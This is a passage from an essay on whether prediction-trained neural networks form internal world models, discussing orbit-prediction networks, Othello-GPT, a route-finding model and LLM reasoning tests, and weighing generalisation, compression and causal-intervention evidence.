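Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The network started with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it never fully learned which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues examined its representation of position, a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. The network therefore couldn't measure distances accurately enough to apply a law that depends on them.

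Liu and colleagues trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to past positions so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. Given 100 past positions, a network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Given only two, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

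A short calculation makes the second result less remarkable. If a planet's last two positions are x₁ and x₂, recorded a time Δt apart, its next position is approximately

x₃ ≈ 2x₂ − x₁ + aΔt²,

where a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only two positions must supply the last term somehow in order to predict well. But a probe that can read all three positions from the network's activity can also recover the acceleration by subtraction, whether or not the network uses it as a step. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't intervene, so they haven't shown that the network reasons from forces. The Keplerian network also predicted orbits more accurately, so a network that has the longer history has no reason to prefer Newton's method.

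Tokens don't always cause this problem. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) compares two models of a simulated environment called Rayworld, one that predicts tokens and one that predicts continuous values. Probes read the state of the environment about equally well from both models.

Lin and colleagues themselves raise a broader objection, that small networks trained on one task reveal little about large language models. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters. That may be so many for this game that the network can keep separate rules that a smaller one would have to combine.

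The evidence on larger models is limited. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people were sitting. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but scored only 0.21 on a version of the same-place test. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often judged a further clue differently depending on which set it had been given. In 2025 they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly did badly at filling in the remaining forces, but the test covered only five solar systems.

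Neither test involved looking inside these models, and stronger ones have since replaced them all. We can't infer what happens inside them from the small networks. But the small networks do show that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of a situation that a network uses, and that nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee such a representation.

### Where the three proposals come apart

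For the network that learned to add modulo 113, generalisation, compression and causal structure all gave the same verdict. They don't for these networks.

Whether a model generalises depends on which new inputs one tries. The shortest-route model handles new journeys but not detours, and the orbit network handles new solar systems but not a new question about them. Othello-GPT does better on these tests, handling both openings that were not in its training data and games with random detours. Judged only by success on unseen games, it would be as good as a program that follows the rules of Othello.

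In terms of compression, it falls somewhere between such a program and a table. There are 3^64, or about 3 × 10^30, ways to fill 64 squares with black discs, white discs or nothing, and 1,036 patterns are enough to find the legal moves on any of them. On a 16 × 16 board, there are about 10^122 ways but only 10,780 patterns, though the rule of the game is no longer than before. Orbits raise a different difficulty, because an ellipse is already a very compact summary of a planet's path. Compression is therefore a reason to prefer Newton's account to Kepler's only if the system must also explain things other than orbits.

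The evidence for causal structure is strongest in Othello-GPT. Changing one square in its internal board changes the moves that depend on that square, even in positions that no game could reach. Block's tree has no branches for impossible positions, so it doesn't allow the same change. The probe's success in reading a location from the taxi model is weaker evidence, because nobody intervened on that location, and the model's responses to detours suggest that it doesn't use the location consistently.

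These findings fit the view that understanding has several aspects. Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as an example of a model that keeps track of a changing state, and the interventions support this description. Freeborn also credits it with an internal model of the rules. That claim is harder to accept without qualification, because the model's version of the rules is spread over hundreds of neurons that each apply to one square.

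Othello-GPT chooses an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, which a simple program for Othello would never do. Lin and colleagues suggest that these mistakes may happen in rare positions where the model's rules for working out the board give the wrong answer. Researchers could check this by reading the internal board just before each mistake.
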